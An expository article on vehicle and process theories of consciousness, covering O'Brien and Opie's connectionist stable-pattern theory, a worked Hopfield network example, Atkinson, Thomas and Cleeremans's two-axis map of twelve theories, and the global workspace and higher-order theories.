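# Vehicle and process theories of consciousness in connectionist cognitive science

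## Representations, computations and connectionist networks

Vehicle theories and process theories are two families of explanation in cognitive science for why some of the information in a brain is conscious while most of it is not. At any moment a brain carries information about the pressure of a chair, the rules of grammar and the way home, but the person experiences very little of it. Vehicle theories hold that a piece of information is conscious because of the kind of physical state that carries it, while process theories hold that it is conscious because of what the system does with that state, such as passing it on to many other parts of the brain at once. *Cognitive Science and Phenomenal Consciousness* (O'Brien and Opie, 1997) drew the distinction in these terms to make room for a vehicle theory built on connectionism, the view that thinking is the activity of networks of simple interconnected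 units.

If a note on a refrigerator reads "no milk", its vehicle is the paper with the ink marks on it, and its content is that the milk has run out. A text message or a shout from the kitchen can have the same content with a different vehicle. The content doesn't have to share the vehicle's properties, so the note can be written in blue ink without being about anything blue. In seeing, the vehicle is presumably some state of nerve cells, and the content is whatever that state conveys about the scene.

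A vehicle theorist explains consciousness by an intrinsic property of the vehicle, one it has whatever happens to it next, while a process theorist explains it by the computations the vehicle takes part in. Similarly, there are two ways to explain why the note on the refrigerator door, out of all the scraps of paper in the house, changes what the family buys. An explanation like the vehicle theorist's is that the note is written in thick dark capitals. One like the process theorist's is that everybody looks at the door before going out, so a note in pencil would have worked as well as one in ink.

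### Phenomenal and access consciousness

"Conscious" has more than one sense, and a theory can succeed for one sense but fail for another. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, calls consciousness a mongrel concept and distinguishes two of its senses. One is phenomenal consciousness, which is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when tasting coffee or having a toothache. Block admits without embarrassment that he cannot give a noncircular definition. He thinks one can only point to cases, such as the difference between hearing a sound from the left and hearing it from the right.

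A state is access-conscious if its content is poised to serve as a premise in reasoning and to guide action and speech rationally. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* explains "poised" as a kind of disposition, so a state can be access-conscious before its content is used. O'Brien and Opie point out that the conditions on reasoning, action and speech are jointly sufficient but not all necessary. For example, someone may be access-conscious of a belief they have no inclination to voice, provided that it can influence their decisions.

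Block illustrates the difference with blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex typically report seeing nothing in a region of their visual field. When asked, some can guess reliably where things there are or how they move, or whether a grid is horizontal or vertical. But they cannot use this information in reasoning or deliberate action. Since both experience and this use of the information are missing, several authors had inferred that the function of experience is to make information usable. Block objects that these patients lack both kinds of consciousness for the blind region. Their inability to use the information rationally is just the absence of access, and the case does not yet establish what experience adds.

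The distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness matters for sorting theories, because most information-processing theories describe machinery for access, and many of their proponents offer them as theories of experience too. O'Brien and Opie, whose own target is phenomenal consciousness, read these proponents charitably, as trying to explain phenomenal consciousness by means of access. On this reading, the proponents are making a claim that could be right or wrong, rather than changing the subject.

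### Neural and computational correlates

Much laboratory research on consciousness looks for its neural correlates. In the philosopher David Chalmers's working definition, a neural correlate is a minimal neural system whose states map onto states of consciousness, so that a given neural state is sufficient, under certain conditions, for the corresponding conscious state. The system must be minimal because otherwise the whole brain would qualify. One common method is to hold the stimulus constant while the experience changes. In binocular rivalry, an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, and the viewer sees the two pictures alternately. Neural activity that switches when the viewer's report switches is a candidate correlate. By the end of the 1990s, the candidates included 40-hertz oscillations in the cortex, certain nuclei of the thalamus (a deep brain structure that exchanges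 signals with the cortex) and certain cells in the temporal lobe.

Anthony Atkinson, Michael Thomas and Axel Cleeremans argued in 2000 that this search should be accompanied by one for computational correlates of consciousness, meaning the kinds of representation, or of operation on representations, that distinguish conscious information from the rest. A correlation alone would not amount to a theory, because even if experience always went with a 40-hertz rhythm, it would remain open whether the rhythm itself mattered or only some function it performed, such as tying an object's colour to its shape, which a different mechanism might perform equally well. Computational correlates could in principle occur in systems made of quite different materials. The three also hoped that the computational approach would let researchers test the assumptions of different models against each other and draw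 on evidence from evolution and child development. They were agnostic about whether any of this would explain why experiences feel like anything at all.

### Classicism and connectionism

A search for computational correlates presupposes some account of what the brain's computations are. Cognitive scientists broadly agree that thinking consists of orderly operations on representations, but they disagree about what the representations and operations are like.

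Classicism is the view that the representations are symbols and that the operations follow rules that respond to the symbols' form. For example, a system might hold two sentences, "if it rains, the match is off" and "it rains". A mechanism compares the second sentence with the words between "if" and the comma in the first. They have the same shape, so it writes out the words after the comma, "the match is off". The procedure requires no understanding of rain or matches. Yet the rule never leads from true sentences to a false one, and many such steps can be combined into complicated reasoning. Classicists think that human cognition always works this way, even in walking and opening the refrigerator.

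O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, hold classicists to a strong version of their thesis. A digital computer can in principle compute any well-defined function, given enough time, so a program that reproduced everything people do would not show that people think in symbols. Classicists must therefore claim, as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn did, that the brain contains physical structures corresponding to the symbols and their parts, and that these structures cause the behaviour.

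Connectionists base their idea of computation on nerve cells, using a framework called parallel distributed processing (PDP). A PDP network consists of simple units, each with a level of activation, that influence one another through connections. Each connection has a weight, which is positive if activity in one unit excites the other and negative if it inhibits it. A unit's new activation depends on its current activation and the sum of its weighted inputs. Under steady input, activation levels typically shift for a while before the network relaxes into a stable pattern. Learning is a change in the weights. On this view, the mind is a coalition of many specialised PDP networks.

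The two kinds of system also store their knowledge differently. In the classical example, the stored sentences are separate from the mechanism that applies the rule to them. In a PDP network, each weight helps store every pattern the network can produce, and the same weights control the network's activity from moment to moment. The network's memory is therefore also its processor, and O'Brien and Opie's case for a vehicle theory relies heavily on this fact.

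Researchers mostly run PDP networks as programs on ordinary digital computers, so connectionist models might be just an unusual sort of classical model. O'Brien and Opie reply that this argument works only against the weak version of classicism. No classicist they know of believes that the brain's parallel hardware first implements a digital machine, which then simulates a network.

### A network of four units

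A very small network can show what relaxing into a stable pattern involves. The design comes from Hopfield's *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). The version here, which uses values of +1 and −1, comes from *The Hopfield Model*, a textbook chapter by Rojas (1996).

Four units each have the value +1 or −1. The pattern to store is x = (+1, −1, +1, −1). The weight between any two units i and j is the product of their values in that pattern:

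wᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ, and no unit has a connection to itself.

Units 1 and 3 have the same value in the pattern, as do units 2 and 4, so each of these pairs has a weight of +1. The units in every other pair have different values, so those weights are −1. Storing the pattern consists only of setting these six weights.

At each step, the network picks a unit at random, multiplies the value of each other unit by the weight of its connection to the chosen unit, adds the three products, and gives the chosen unit the sign of the total. The starting state s = (+1, +1, +1, −1) is a copy of the pattern with an error at unit 2. That unit receives (−1)(+1) from unit 1, (−1)(+1) from unit 3 and (+1)(−1) from unit 4. The total is −3, so its value flips from +1 to −1.

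| Unit | Value at the start | Summed input at the start | Value after settling | Summed input after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| 2 | +1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The order of picking makes no difference here. Units 1, 3 and 4 already have the sign of their input, so nothing changes until unit 2's turn. After it flips, all four units have the sign of their input and nothing changes again.

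Hopfield borrowed from physics a way of seeing why such a network settles. Give each state of the network an energy,

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over all i and j and the half corrects for counting every pair twice. (Nothing here is measured in joules.) There are six pairs. In the starting state three of them contribute +1 to the sum and three contribute −1, so E = 0. In the final state all six contribute +1, and E = −6. The drop is no accident. Flipping a unit changes the energy by twice the product of its old value and its summed input, here 2 × (+1) × (−3) = −6. A unit flips only when value and input have opposite signs, so every flip takes the energy down, and with just sixteen possible states the descent must come to an end.

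The argument requires the weight between any two units to be the same in both directions. Rojas describes a network of two units, with a weight of +1 one way and −1 the other, that cycles endlessly through its four states. In Hopfield's simulations of 30 units with random, asymmetric weights, a stable state was still the most common outcome, but some runs ended in a cycle or wandered irregularly within a small region of the state space. Whether a network stabilizes therefore depends on its weights.

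Running the four-unit network does not change its weights. The activity along the way, including the wrong value at unit 2, lasts only until the network settles into the stable pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1), which persists until something disturbs it. O'Brien and Opie identify experiences with stable patterns in real neural networks, not with weights or passing activity.

The mirror image of the pattern, (−1, +1, −1, +1), is equally stable and also has an energy of −6, although nobody set out to store it. A starting state with two errors is equally far from the pattern and its mirror image. Its energy is +2, updating any unit would flip it, and the first flip determines which of the two the network settles into. Larger networks can store several patterns in one set of weights by summing the weights for each pattern. Hopfield found that a network of 100 units almost always recalled 5 random patterns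 exactly. With 15 patterns, only about half led to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into quite different states.

Units in PDP models usually vary continuously instead of switching between two values, and Hopfield used on/off units to approximate neurons whose firing rate rises smoothly with voltage. Connectionists disagree about how closely any of these models resembles a brain. O'Brien and Opie regard the PDP framework as an idealized description of real neural networks, in which activation levels represent firing rates, weights represent the effects of synapses, and neurochemistry is left out. Paul Smolensky places the framework a level further from the biology. O'Brien and Opie do not assume that toy models work the way people do. They cite NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to turn written text into speech sounds, as evidence of how much a simple network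 can do, but think it implausible that human readers do it in the same way.

### From the distinction to a map of theories

In 1997 O'Brien and Opie argued that process theories treat an experience as a collection of effects on memory and behaviour, whereas most people think their experiences cause what they think and do next. A vehicle theory would avoid having to choose between that intuition and a computational explanation. Their 1999 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* presented a connectionist version of such a theory, and the journal published it with commentaries, including one by Thomas and Atkinson.

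In the same year, Atkinson and Thomas (1999), in *What makes us conscious?*, combined the vehicle/process distinction with a second one, between theories that posit machinery dedicated to consciousness and theories that do not, and sorted nine theories into the resulting two-by-two table. They were already uneasy about the line between vehicle and process, and concluded that it was better to think of a continuum, along which theories differ in how much weight they give to computation and how much to its physical implementation. Their 2000 review with Cleeremans, in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, classified twelve theories, eight of them as process theories.

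## How to classify a theory on the two-dimensional map

Atkinson, Thomas and Cleeremans (2000), in *Consciousness*, turned the two distinctions of the 1999 table into the axes of a map with four quadrants. The first axis separates vehicle theories, which trace consciousness to a kind of representation, from process theories, which trace it to a kind of processing. The second separates specialized theories, which require a dedicated mechanism, from non-specialized theories, on which any part of the brain can qualify.

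They gave no instructions for placing a new theory, but the way they handle their twelve examples comes down to four questions:

1. Which kind of consciousness does the theory explain?
2. Does it appeal to what representational vehicles are, or to what they do?
3. Does it need machinery dedicated to consciousness?
4. How central are these features to the explanation?

### Asking the questions

The first step is to identify the kind of consciousness in question, because one theory can belong in different places on the map for different kinds. Besides phenomenal and access consciousness, Atkinson and colleagues use two more of Block's senses, monitoring consciousness and self-consciousness. Monitoring consciousness is awareness of one's sensations and percepts, as distinct from simply having them, as when someone with a toothache notices that the ache has got worse since lunch. Self-consciousness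 is awareness of oneself, as when the same person thinks of themselves as someone who puts off dental appointments.

Each question needs its own answer, because the map includes process theories of experience and a vehicle theory that covers access. The first answer can still seem to settle the second. Access is a matter of relations between systems, which suggests a process theory, while philosophers often describe experience as having an intrinsic quality, which suggests a vehicle theory.

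Two thought experiments, which follow from the definitions, help classify a theory as vehicle or process. In the first, we take a content that the theory counts as conscious and disconnect it from everything that would normally use it, leaving its vehicle unchanged. The content is still conscious on a vehicle theory but not on a process theory. In the second, we keep the connections but replace the vehicle with a physical state that plays the same functional role and lacks the property that the vehicle theory requires for consciousness. The content is then still conscious on a process theory but no longer conscious on a vehicle theory.

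A specialized theory posits something like a consciousness module, a mechanism specialized for producing experience, whose contents are the contents of that experience. The usual candidates are temporary memory stores and central executive systems. Theorists who reject such a module can say either that the contents of visual experience are just the contents of networks in the visual system, whose function is seeing, or that experience emerges from many components acting together, none of which is responsible for it alone. A quick check is whether the same property or process would make a content conscious elsewhere in the brain.

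A theory's distance along each axis of the figure represents how strongly its proponents rely on that feature as the core of their explanation, so two theories in the same quadrant can be far apart. Atkinson and colleagues describe the placements as their "best guess". A rough way to judge this distance is to imagine a theorist giving up the feature and see how much of the explanation is left.

### Atkinson and Shiffrin's short-term store

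The specialized vehicle quadrant contains only one model, which Atkinson and Shiffrin did not present as a theory of consciousness. *The Control Processes of Short-term Memory* (1971) describes their model of human memory, which *Scientific American* published that August as *The Control of Short-Term Memory* (1971). (Richard Atkinson is not the Atkinson who drew the map.) Information from the senses enters a short-term store that holds perhaps seven to nine digits. While it is there, the person may copy it into a long-term store, and related information may enter the short-term store from the long-term one. For example, someone who sees a picture of a triangle soon has the word "triangle" in the short-term store too.

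Atkinson and colleagues read two claims into this model. The first is that the contents of experience are the contents of the short-term store, which makes the theory specialized. The second is that a representation belongs to the store only while its activation exceeds a threshold. Activation is a property of the vehicle, so the second claim makes this a vehicle theory. They take the theory to cover both access and phenomenal consciousness.

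On the map, this is a vehicle theory, because a representation's activation is what makes it conscious. A reader of the original could easily classify it as a process theory, since most of it is about "control processes", which are things people choose to do with information, such as repeating a phone number under their breath or turning a list into a mental picture. But these processes explain how a representation reaches the activation threshold and stays above it.

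In one of Atkinson and Shiffrin's experiments, people saw five consonants for 2.5 seconds and then listened for brief tones in white noise for 1, 8 or 40 seconds. The listening task was hard enough that they missed about a quarter of the tones. The experimenters told them not to rehearse the letters and paid them only for their performance on the other tasks. When tested immediately after the tones, people remembered the letters almost perfectly, however long they had listened. They did much worse if they had to do 30 seconds of arithmetic between the tones and the test. Atkinson and Shiffrin concluded that the arithmetic had pushed the letters out of the short-term store, while listening for tones had not.

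If the listeners really did not rehearse, the letters stayed in the store, unused, for up to 40 seconds. The listeners were conscious of the letters the whole time if being in the store is enough for consciousness, but not if consciousness requires rehearsal or some other active use. We can't tell from the experiment which is true, because the reports that Atkinson and Shiffrin mention are about whether people were aware of rehearsing, not whether they were aware of the letters.

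The placement has weak spots on both axes. Atkinson and Shiffrin wrote only that they "tend to equate" the short-term store with consciousness, and added that nobody could verify such a statement scientifically. They described structures as active or inactive but gave no threshold. They also allowed that the short-term store might be just the currently active part of the long-term store. In that case there is no separate mechanism, any part of long-term memory could become conscious by becoming active, and the theory belongs with the non-specialized vehicle theories. The specialized vehicle quadrant would then be empty. The position is still coherent and someone could defend it, but no one on the map set out to do so.

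### Schacter's conscious awareness system

In *Toward a cognitive neuropsychology of awareness*, Schacter (1990) restated a model he had designed to explain how some brain-damaged patients can know things without being aware of knowing them. People with prosopagnosia, for instance, cannot recognize the faces of their own family. Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio found that a patient with severe prosopagnosia had larger skin conductance responses (a sign of slight sweating) to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, although none of the faces seemed familiar to the patient. Edward de Haan, Andrew Young and Freda Newcombe found that another patient could tell whether two faces were the same more quickly if the faces were familiar.

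In Schacter's model, separate modules handle different kinds of knowledge. A module can affect behaviour on its own, but the person becomes aware of its output only if that output reaches a separate conscious awareness system. This system is also the gateway to the executive system, which initiates voluntary action. Damage to the awareness system should disturb awareness of everything, but patients with impaired awareness typically lose awareness of only one kind of knowledge. Schacter therefore suggested that the module and the awareness system might both be intact in these patients, with the connection between them broken.

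The broken connection shows where the theory falls on both axes. The face module can represent a familiar face in the same way before and after the break, and only the destination of its output changes. This is the first thought experiment, with an injury making the change. Because awareness disappears, the theory is a process theory. It is specialized because the output has to reach one particular system. Atkinson and colleagues treat it as the standard example of this quadrant. On their account, the awareness system underpins phenomenal consciousness, while access consciousness requires both that system and the executive system.

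Classifying a theory involves judging how central its dedicated machinery is. Schacter called the awareness system "merely a convenient shorthand" for the idea that awareness requires processing beyond the modules. That idea would survive if he removed the system from his diagram, so he seems more committed to process than to a special mechanism.

He was also careful about when the evidence calls for such a mechanism. Suppose a patient with amnesia sees the word "table" in a list. Later, an experimenter asks for the first word that comes to mind beginning with "tab", and the patient says "table" without remembering the list. The memory of seeing the list may be intact but cut off from the awareness system. Or the patient may have no record of when and where the word appeared, and so nothing to be aware of. The word would then come to mind only because it was recently active. The second explanation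 doesn't involve an awareness system, though it doesn't rule one out.

Schacter thought the cut-off explanation would have strong support if amnesic patients' behaviour revealed knowledge of when and where an event happened, even though they could not consciously recall it. Nobody had produced such evidence by 1990. He thought the findings on faces were perhaps the best support for a disconnection. So a patient's lack of awareness of something is not automatically evidence for a specialized theory.

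### Stable patterns and the dynamic core

The two remaining standard examples both use the word "stable" but fall on opposite sides of the vehicle/process line.

O'Brien and Opie identify experience with stable patterns of activation. Theirs is a vehicle theory, even though they point out that stability helps one network pass information to another, because they deny that a pattern must have any such effect for the person to experience its content. Damage might prevent the effects and leave the experience. The theory is also non-specialized, because the "multitude of consciousness-making mechanisms" they describe in the brain are ordinary networks for colour, motion, the position of the limbs and so on. Each contributes its own piece of experience by representing its own subject matter.

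In O'Brien and Opie's account of access, only stable patterns can communicate usefully between networks and so contribute to coherent action. Atkinson and colleagues class this part of the theory as a process account. An accurate entry for O'Brien and Opie would therefore list a vehicle theory of phenomenal consciousness, with a process theory of access built on top of it.

In the dynamic core hypothesis of the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman, strong, stable patterns of two-way signalling between many widely separated brain areas integrate information from those areas. Which areas take part keeps changing. The information they handle at a given moment makes up the contents of experience. A person can report, reason from and act on this same information, so phenomenal and access consciousness change together.

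Atkinson and colleagues call Tononi and Edelman's theory a process theory because it makes consciousness depend on two-way signalling across the brain rather than on an inherent property of the representations. If a group of neurons in the visual cortex kept firing exactly as before but lost its two-way signalling with the rest of the brain, Tononi and Edelman would have to say that its content had dropped out of consciousness. O'Brien and Opie would have to say that the experience continued, provided the group's pattern of activation was still stable.

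Tononi and Edelman's theory counts as non-specialized, even though it gives a crucial role to the thalamus and cortex. A brain region makes a theory specialized only if the theory claims that the region is there solely or mainly to produce consciousness, and they don't claim this about these areas.

The dynamic core theory is easy to misclassify, and the paper that proposes the map comes close to doing so. It lists properties of representations that theorists have linked to consciousness, such as stability, strength and distinctiveness, and cites Tononi and Edelman's 1998 article among the examples. A reader who stopped there would put the dynamic core on the vehicle side.

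### All twelve placements

The other eight theories come from different fields. Bernard Baars is a psychologist, and Peter Carruthers and Daniel Dennett are philosophers. Edmund Rolls, Susan Greenfield and Christof Koch are neuroscientists. Koch's co-author, Francis Crick, was a molecular biologist. Stephen Grossberg builds mathematical models of neural networks. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed the last theory together.

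In the table, P stands for phenomenal consciousness, A for access, M for monitoring and S for self-consciousness. The first letter listed for a theory marks the kind it mainly addresses.

| Quadrant | Theory | What makes a content conscious | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized vehicle | Atkinson and Shiffrin | Activation above a threshold, which puts it in the short-term store | A, P |
| Specialized process | Schacter | Reaching the conscious awareness system, and through it the executive system | A, P |
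| Specialized process | Baars | Being in the global workspace, and so available for guiding action | A, P |
| Specialized process | Carruthers | A higher-order thought about the mental state | A, P |
| Specialized process | Rolls | A higher-order thought, for which the language systems are critical | A, P |
| Non-specialized vehicle | O'Brien and Opie | A stable pattern of activation | P, A |
| Non-specialized vehicle | Greenfield | The sheer amount of firing in the cortex as one representation comes to dominate | P |
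| Non-specialized vehicle | Penrose and Hameroff | Quantum events in tiny protein structures inside neurons | P |
| Non-specialized process | Tononi and Edelman | Two-way signalling that integrates many brain areas | P, A |
| Non-specialized process | Dennett | Driving the behaviour that observers use as a measure of consciousness | A, M, S |
| Non-specialized process | Crick and Koch | Synchronous firing in the visual cortex, which may bind features together | P |
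| Non-specialized process | Grossberg | Resonance between top-down and bottom-up information | P, A |

Four theories are specialized process theories, four are non-specialized process theories, three are non-specialized vehicle theories and one is a specialized vehicle theory. Atkinson and colleagues remark that "the bulk of the models" are in the specialized process quadrant, but their figure shows only a third of the theories there, the same as in the non-specialized process quadrant. Their lists for each quadrant agree with the figure, as does their later comment that there is no clear trend for or against dedicated mechanisms. The remark looks like a slip, though it is true that most of the theories are process theories.

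Even that majority of eight to four shouldn't carry much weight, because the map covers only what its authors call "a small selection" of theories, chosen to illustrate a range of assumptions. They did say that, judging by the weight of opinion, future explanations would be process-based. They considered all three non-specialized vehicle theories especially speculative, and thought that converging evidence from neuroscience favoured Baars over Schacter and Carruthers. A theory's place on the map identifies what sort of claim the theorist is making, but theories in the same quadrant can differ in quality.

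### Different quadrants for different kinds of consciousness

In the last column, all five specialized theories have access consciousness as their main target, and six of the seven non-specialized theories, all but Dennett's, have phenomenal consciousness. Atkinson and colleagues notice this tendency and ask whether a theorist has to choose a single quadrant. For example, if the feeling of an experience turned out to have nothing to do with computation, the right combination might be a vehicle theory of phenomenal consciousness and process theories of the other three kinds.

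This would resolve some apparent disagreements. Someone who holds that stable patterns produce experiences can accept that a workspace makes information available for speech and planning, provided that neither claim is also meant to explain the other kind of consciousness. But Baars would reject this compromise, because he holds that phenomenal consciousness is access consciousness, which on his view leaves nothing for a vehicle theory to explain.

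The vehicle/process axis is less closely related to the kind of consciousness a theory targets. Three of the four vehicle theories mainly target experience, as one might expect, but so do three of the eight process theories. In this small sample, knowing that a theory is mainly about access helps more in predicting whether it posits dedicated machinery than whether it is a vehicle or a process theory.

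### Evolution and development

Consciousness presumably appeared at some point in the history of life, and it appears again as each individual develops. Specialized and non-specialized theories leave different things to explain about both.

A specialized theory raises the question of where the dedicated mechanism came from. Atkinson and colleagues find an answer easy to imagine for access consciousness. An animal whose separate processors can share information may behave more flexibly, and natural selection would favour this in some environments. A child gains something similar by not only mastering a skill but also understanding the structure of the problem, because the child can then use the same knowledge by analogy elsewhere.

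A non-specialized theory does not have to account for a new organ. Consciousness may emerge once a nervous system becomes complex enough, first over the course of evolution and then again as each organism grows. This proposal leaves the kind and amount of complexity largely unspecified. It fits the dynamic core theory well, because the dynamic core needs many areas in two-way contact. It fits O'Brien and Opie's theory less well, because that theory seems to need only a real neural network that settles into a stable pattern. On their view, a simple animal might have a little experience long before much complexity evolved.

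The appeal to flexible behaviour explains only access consciousness. It explains why an animal would benefit from sharing information among its processors, but not why the sharing should feel like anything. Atkinson and colleagues allow one exception, the view that pain cannot really motivate an animal unless it hurts. On that view the feeling itself affects behaviour, so selection could favour it.

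In the nine-theory version of 1999, Atkinson and Thomas described the specialized axis as dynamic. Components that start out non-specialized may become conscious over evolutionary or developmental time, so a brain might move along the axis. In the 2000 version, the theories have fixed positions, and each theorist must explain this evolutionary or developmental history. Atkinson and Thomas also ended the 1999 paper more pessimistically. They credited recent progress to an emphasis on computation, but thought that it had brought nobody closer to understanding why experience should arise from certain computational events. A year later, with Cleeremans, they allowed that growing knowledge of the correlates might one day bridge this gap, or change the concept of experience so much that the gap disappears.

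### Common misclassifications

Most mistakes come from sorting theories by their vocabulary. "Short-term memory" sounds like the name of a process, and many theories that use the term are process theories. Atkinson and colleagues cite Donald Norman and Tim Shallice's 1986 theory as an example, in which short-term memory matters because of its role in an executive system. On such a theory, a representation is conscious because the executive system is using it. On Atkinson and colleagues' reading of Atkinson and Shiffrin, a representation is conscious because it is active enough. The two theories can belong in different quadrants even if they give the same account of which items are in memory and how many will fit.

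Another mistake is to confuse a dispute about where in the brain consciousness arises with one between vehicle and process theories. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it. If a small green square in the middle of a red circle falls on the blind spot, the square vanishes and the circle looks complete. Dennett holds that the brain merely retrieves the concept of a circle, without recreating the activity a real red centre would cause. Patricia Churchland and Vilayanur Ramachandran hold that the visual system fills in the missing part at an early stage. As Atkinson and colleagues point out, either view could be a vehicle theory or a process theory. The dispute is more relevant to the map's other axis, because the idea that perceptual systems themselves generate experience fits better with a non-specialized theory.

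Physical-sounding language is no better as a guide. Crick and Koch count as process theorists even though synchronous firing in the visual cortex, like stable firing, looks like a property of vehicles. They think synchrony is important because it might bind together an object's features, such as its colour and shape. A theorist who said that synchrony in the same neurons produces experience whether or not it binds anything would hold a vehicle theory, though a recording of the neurons would look the same under both theories.

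## Process theories and what access must do

Process theorists agree that a vehicle must do something before its content is conscious. Each must still specify what the vehicle does, how many other systems must be involved, and whether those systems must use the content or only be able to use it.

The choice between use and availability is easy to overlook because theorists of both kinds speak of "access". Suppose a woman is reading in the kitchen while the refrigerator hums. She could mention the hum if somebody asked, but nobody does, and she neither thinks about it nor remembers it later. She experiences the hum if availability for speech and reasoning is enough for consciousness, but not if her brain has to use the information.

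It is also hard to say how many systems must be involved. Almost every active neuron affects some other neuron, so if any such effect were enough for consciousness, nearly everything in the brain would be conscious. O'Brien and Opie note that anyone who explains consciousness by widespread access has to say how widespread that access must be, a problem like the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. They don't claim an advantage here, because critics can ask them how complex a stable pattern has to be.

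### Competition, entry and broadcast

O'Brien and Opie take Baars's (1988) global workspace theory as their representative process theory. Seth and Bayne (2022), in *Theories of consciousness*, trace the idea to "blackboard" programs in artificial intelligence, in which specialised processors exchange information through a central store.

In Baars's theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work unconsciously and in parallel. They compete to get their messages into the workspace, and several may form a coalition that pushes out its rivals. Only a few can succeed at a time, because processors often send contradictory messages and the workspace has to coordinate them. The workspace then broadcasts the winning message throughout the brain, and the content of that message is conscious.

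For example, a driver may see a ball roll into the road while a passenger is talking. The processors for shape and motion support each other, perhaps with help from a memory that children run after balls, and their message wins. It reaches the systems that control the driver's foot and voice and those that store memories, so the driver brakes, shouts and later remembers the incident. The passenger's sentence loses the competition, even if the driver's speech processors had already processed most of it.

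Broadcast makes the news of the ball conscious. Competing is not enough, since the losing messages competed too, and the physical make-up of the vehicles is secondary. Seth and Bayne put the core claim strongly when they say that wide accessibility to systems such as attention, evaluation, memory and verbal report *constitutes* conscious experience, so broadcasting does not produce the experience as a further result.

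### Ignition

In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and a colleague proposed a neural version of the workspace. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) includes a recent statement of the theory by Dehaene, based on a 2022 public debate between proponents of rival theories. He describes the workspace as a network of neurons whose long axons link distant parts of the brain. These neurons are spread over several regions, including the parietal and prefrontal cortex, and he considers it a common error to read the theory as a claim about the prefrontal cortex alone.

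A stimulus sets off a wave of activity in the sensory areas. If the signal is strong enough and the person is attending to it, it activates workspace neurons, which send signals back and amplify the sensory activity. The sensory areas then send stronger signals forward. Past a certain point, activity in this loop rises abruptly and becomes self-sustaining, a transition Dehaene calls ignition. Some of the workspace neurons now encode the content by their firing, while inhibition suppresses the others. The pattern lasts at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and can long outlast a brief stimulus.

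A made-up example shows why such a loop has a threshold. Suppose a group of workspace neurons switches on when its total input reaches 1 and, while on, sends itself an input of 1.2 through the loop. A stimulus of 0.9 leaves the group off, so no activity remains when the stimulus ends. A stimulus of 1.1 switches it on, and it stays on afterward because it still receives 1.2 from itself. A competing group could then switch it off with an inhibition of 0.3, which would lower its total input to 0.9. Attention could help the weaker stimulus switch the group on by adding the missing 0.1.

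Like the network of four units, the ignited workspace has settled into a pattern that its own connections maintain. Dehaene's theory resembles O'Brien and Opie's in this respect, but the two disagree about whether a stable pattern in the visual cortex is already an experience. O'Brien and Opie hold that it is, and they suggest that a pattern may count as stable if it lasts for some tens of milliseconds. For Dehaene, such a pattern is processing that may or may not lead to an experience.

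Dehaene lists five reasons why information in the brain may stay nonconscious. The right-hand column below applies O'Brien and Opie's theory to each.

| Dehaene's reason | On O'Brien and Opie's theory |
|---|---|
| The information exists only in the strengths of synapses | Nonconscious |
| No small group of specialised neurons encodes it explicitly by firing | Nonconscious, unless a stable pattern across a larger network encodes it |
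| The neurons that encode it are disconnected from the workspace | Conscious if the pattern is stable |
| The firing is a brief, unstable wave, too weak to cause ignition | Nonconscious |
| Attention is on another stimulus or task | Conscious if the pattern is stable |

The theories clearly part ways over disconnected neurons, as vehicle and process theories always do, and over unattended stimuli.

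Other process theorists think that consciousness requires much less signalling. Victor Lamme holds that two-way signalling within the visual cortex is enough for a visual experience, and that signalling across the whole brain only makes the experience available for report. He expects workspace theorists to reply that what he calls an experience is still preconscious. He thinks choosing between the two views is almost a matter of taste as long as each side uses its own criterion for consciousness.

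### The workspace theory in 2025

Dehaene now describes consciousness as a computational property of certain kinds of information processing, and holds that machines could in principle have the architecture behind it. With Sid Kouider and Hakwan Lau, he distinguishes three levels of computation. C0 covers everything a system can do without consciousness. In C1, a system selects a piece of information and broadcasts it through a workspace. C2 is a system's ability to represent itself, so that it knows, for instance, what it does and doesn't know. He treats C1 and C2 as separate dimensions of consciousness.

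Dehaene intends the theory to cover both what a person experiences at a given moment and which mental processes require consciousness. It also applies beyond perception. If someone is conscious of having made a mistake or of being sad, that information must be in the workspace. Ignition can also start from within, as when someone remembers something with their eyes closed. Dehaene predicts that researchers could in principle read any conscious content from the activity of workspace neurons, and that when an illusion distorts what a person sees, they would find the distorted version there.

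The workspace handles one conscious task at a time, and other contents are held in temporary stores. The single object in the workspace can still have many features, so someone can be conscious of a speaker's face, voice and words together. Dehaene accepts that it would count strongly against the theory if experiments showed people experiencing two incompatible contents at the same moment.

Even if all this is right, it may explain less about experience than Dehaene hopes. Seth and Bayne use the example of binocular rivalry, in which one eye is shown a house and the other a face. The workspace theory is meant to explain why the viewer is conscious of the house rather than the face at a given moment. But it offers no direct account of why seeing a house is a different experience from seeing a face. Reading "house" from the workspace neurons would show which experience the viewer was having,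 but would not explain why the two experiences differ.

### Higher-order theories

On a higher-order theory, a state is conscious because the person has another state that represents it. Higher-order theorists require a representation with content such as "I have a visual experience of a moving dot", which is about the person's own representation, whereas a representation of a moving dot is about the dot. A state does not represent an earlier one merely by coming later in processing. A neuron that responds to faces may depend on neurons that respond to edges, but it represents faces, not those neurons.

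O'Brien and Opie count this as a kind of process theory. The vehicle that represents the dot can be the same whether or not anything else represents it, so its intrinsic properties can't be what makes its content conscious. The higher-order state doesn't have to be conscious. It is conscious only if a third state represents it, which is how these theorists avoid an endless series of conscious states.

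Workspace and higher-order theorists can disagree about whether a representation is conscious. Stephen Fleming, who presents the higher-order view in Mudrik and colleagues' article, thinks the brain may broadcast a representation quite widely, and use it to control behaviour, without the person being conscious of it. If the representation of the dot has reached the workspace and been broadcast, Dehaene must call it conscious, whereas Fleming's answer would depend on whether the brain is also monitoring it. Dehaene assigns this monitoring to C2, and a content can be conscious in his C1 sense without it.

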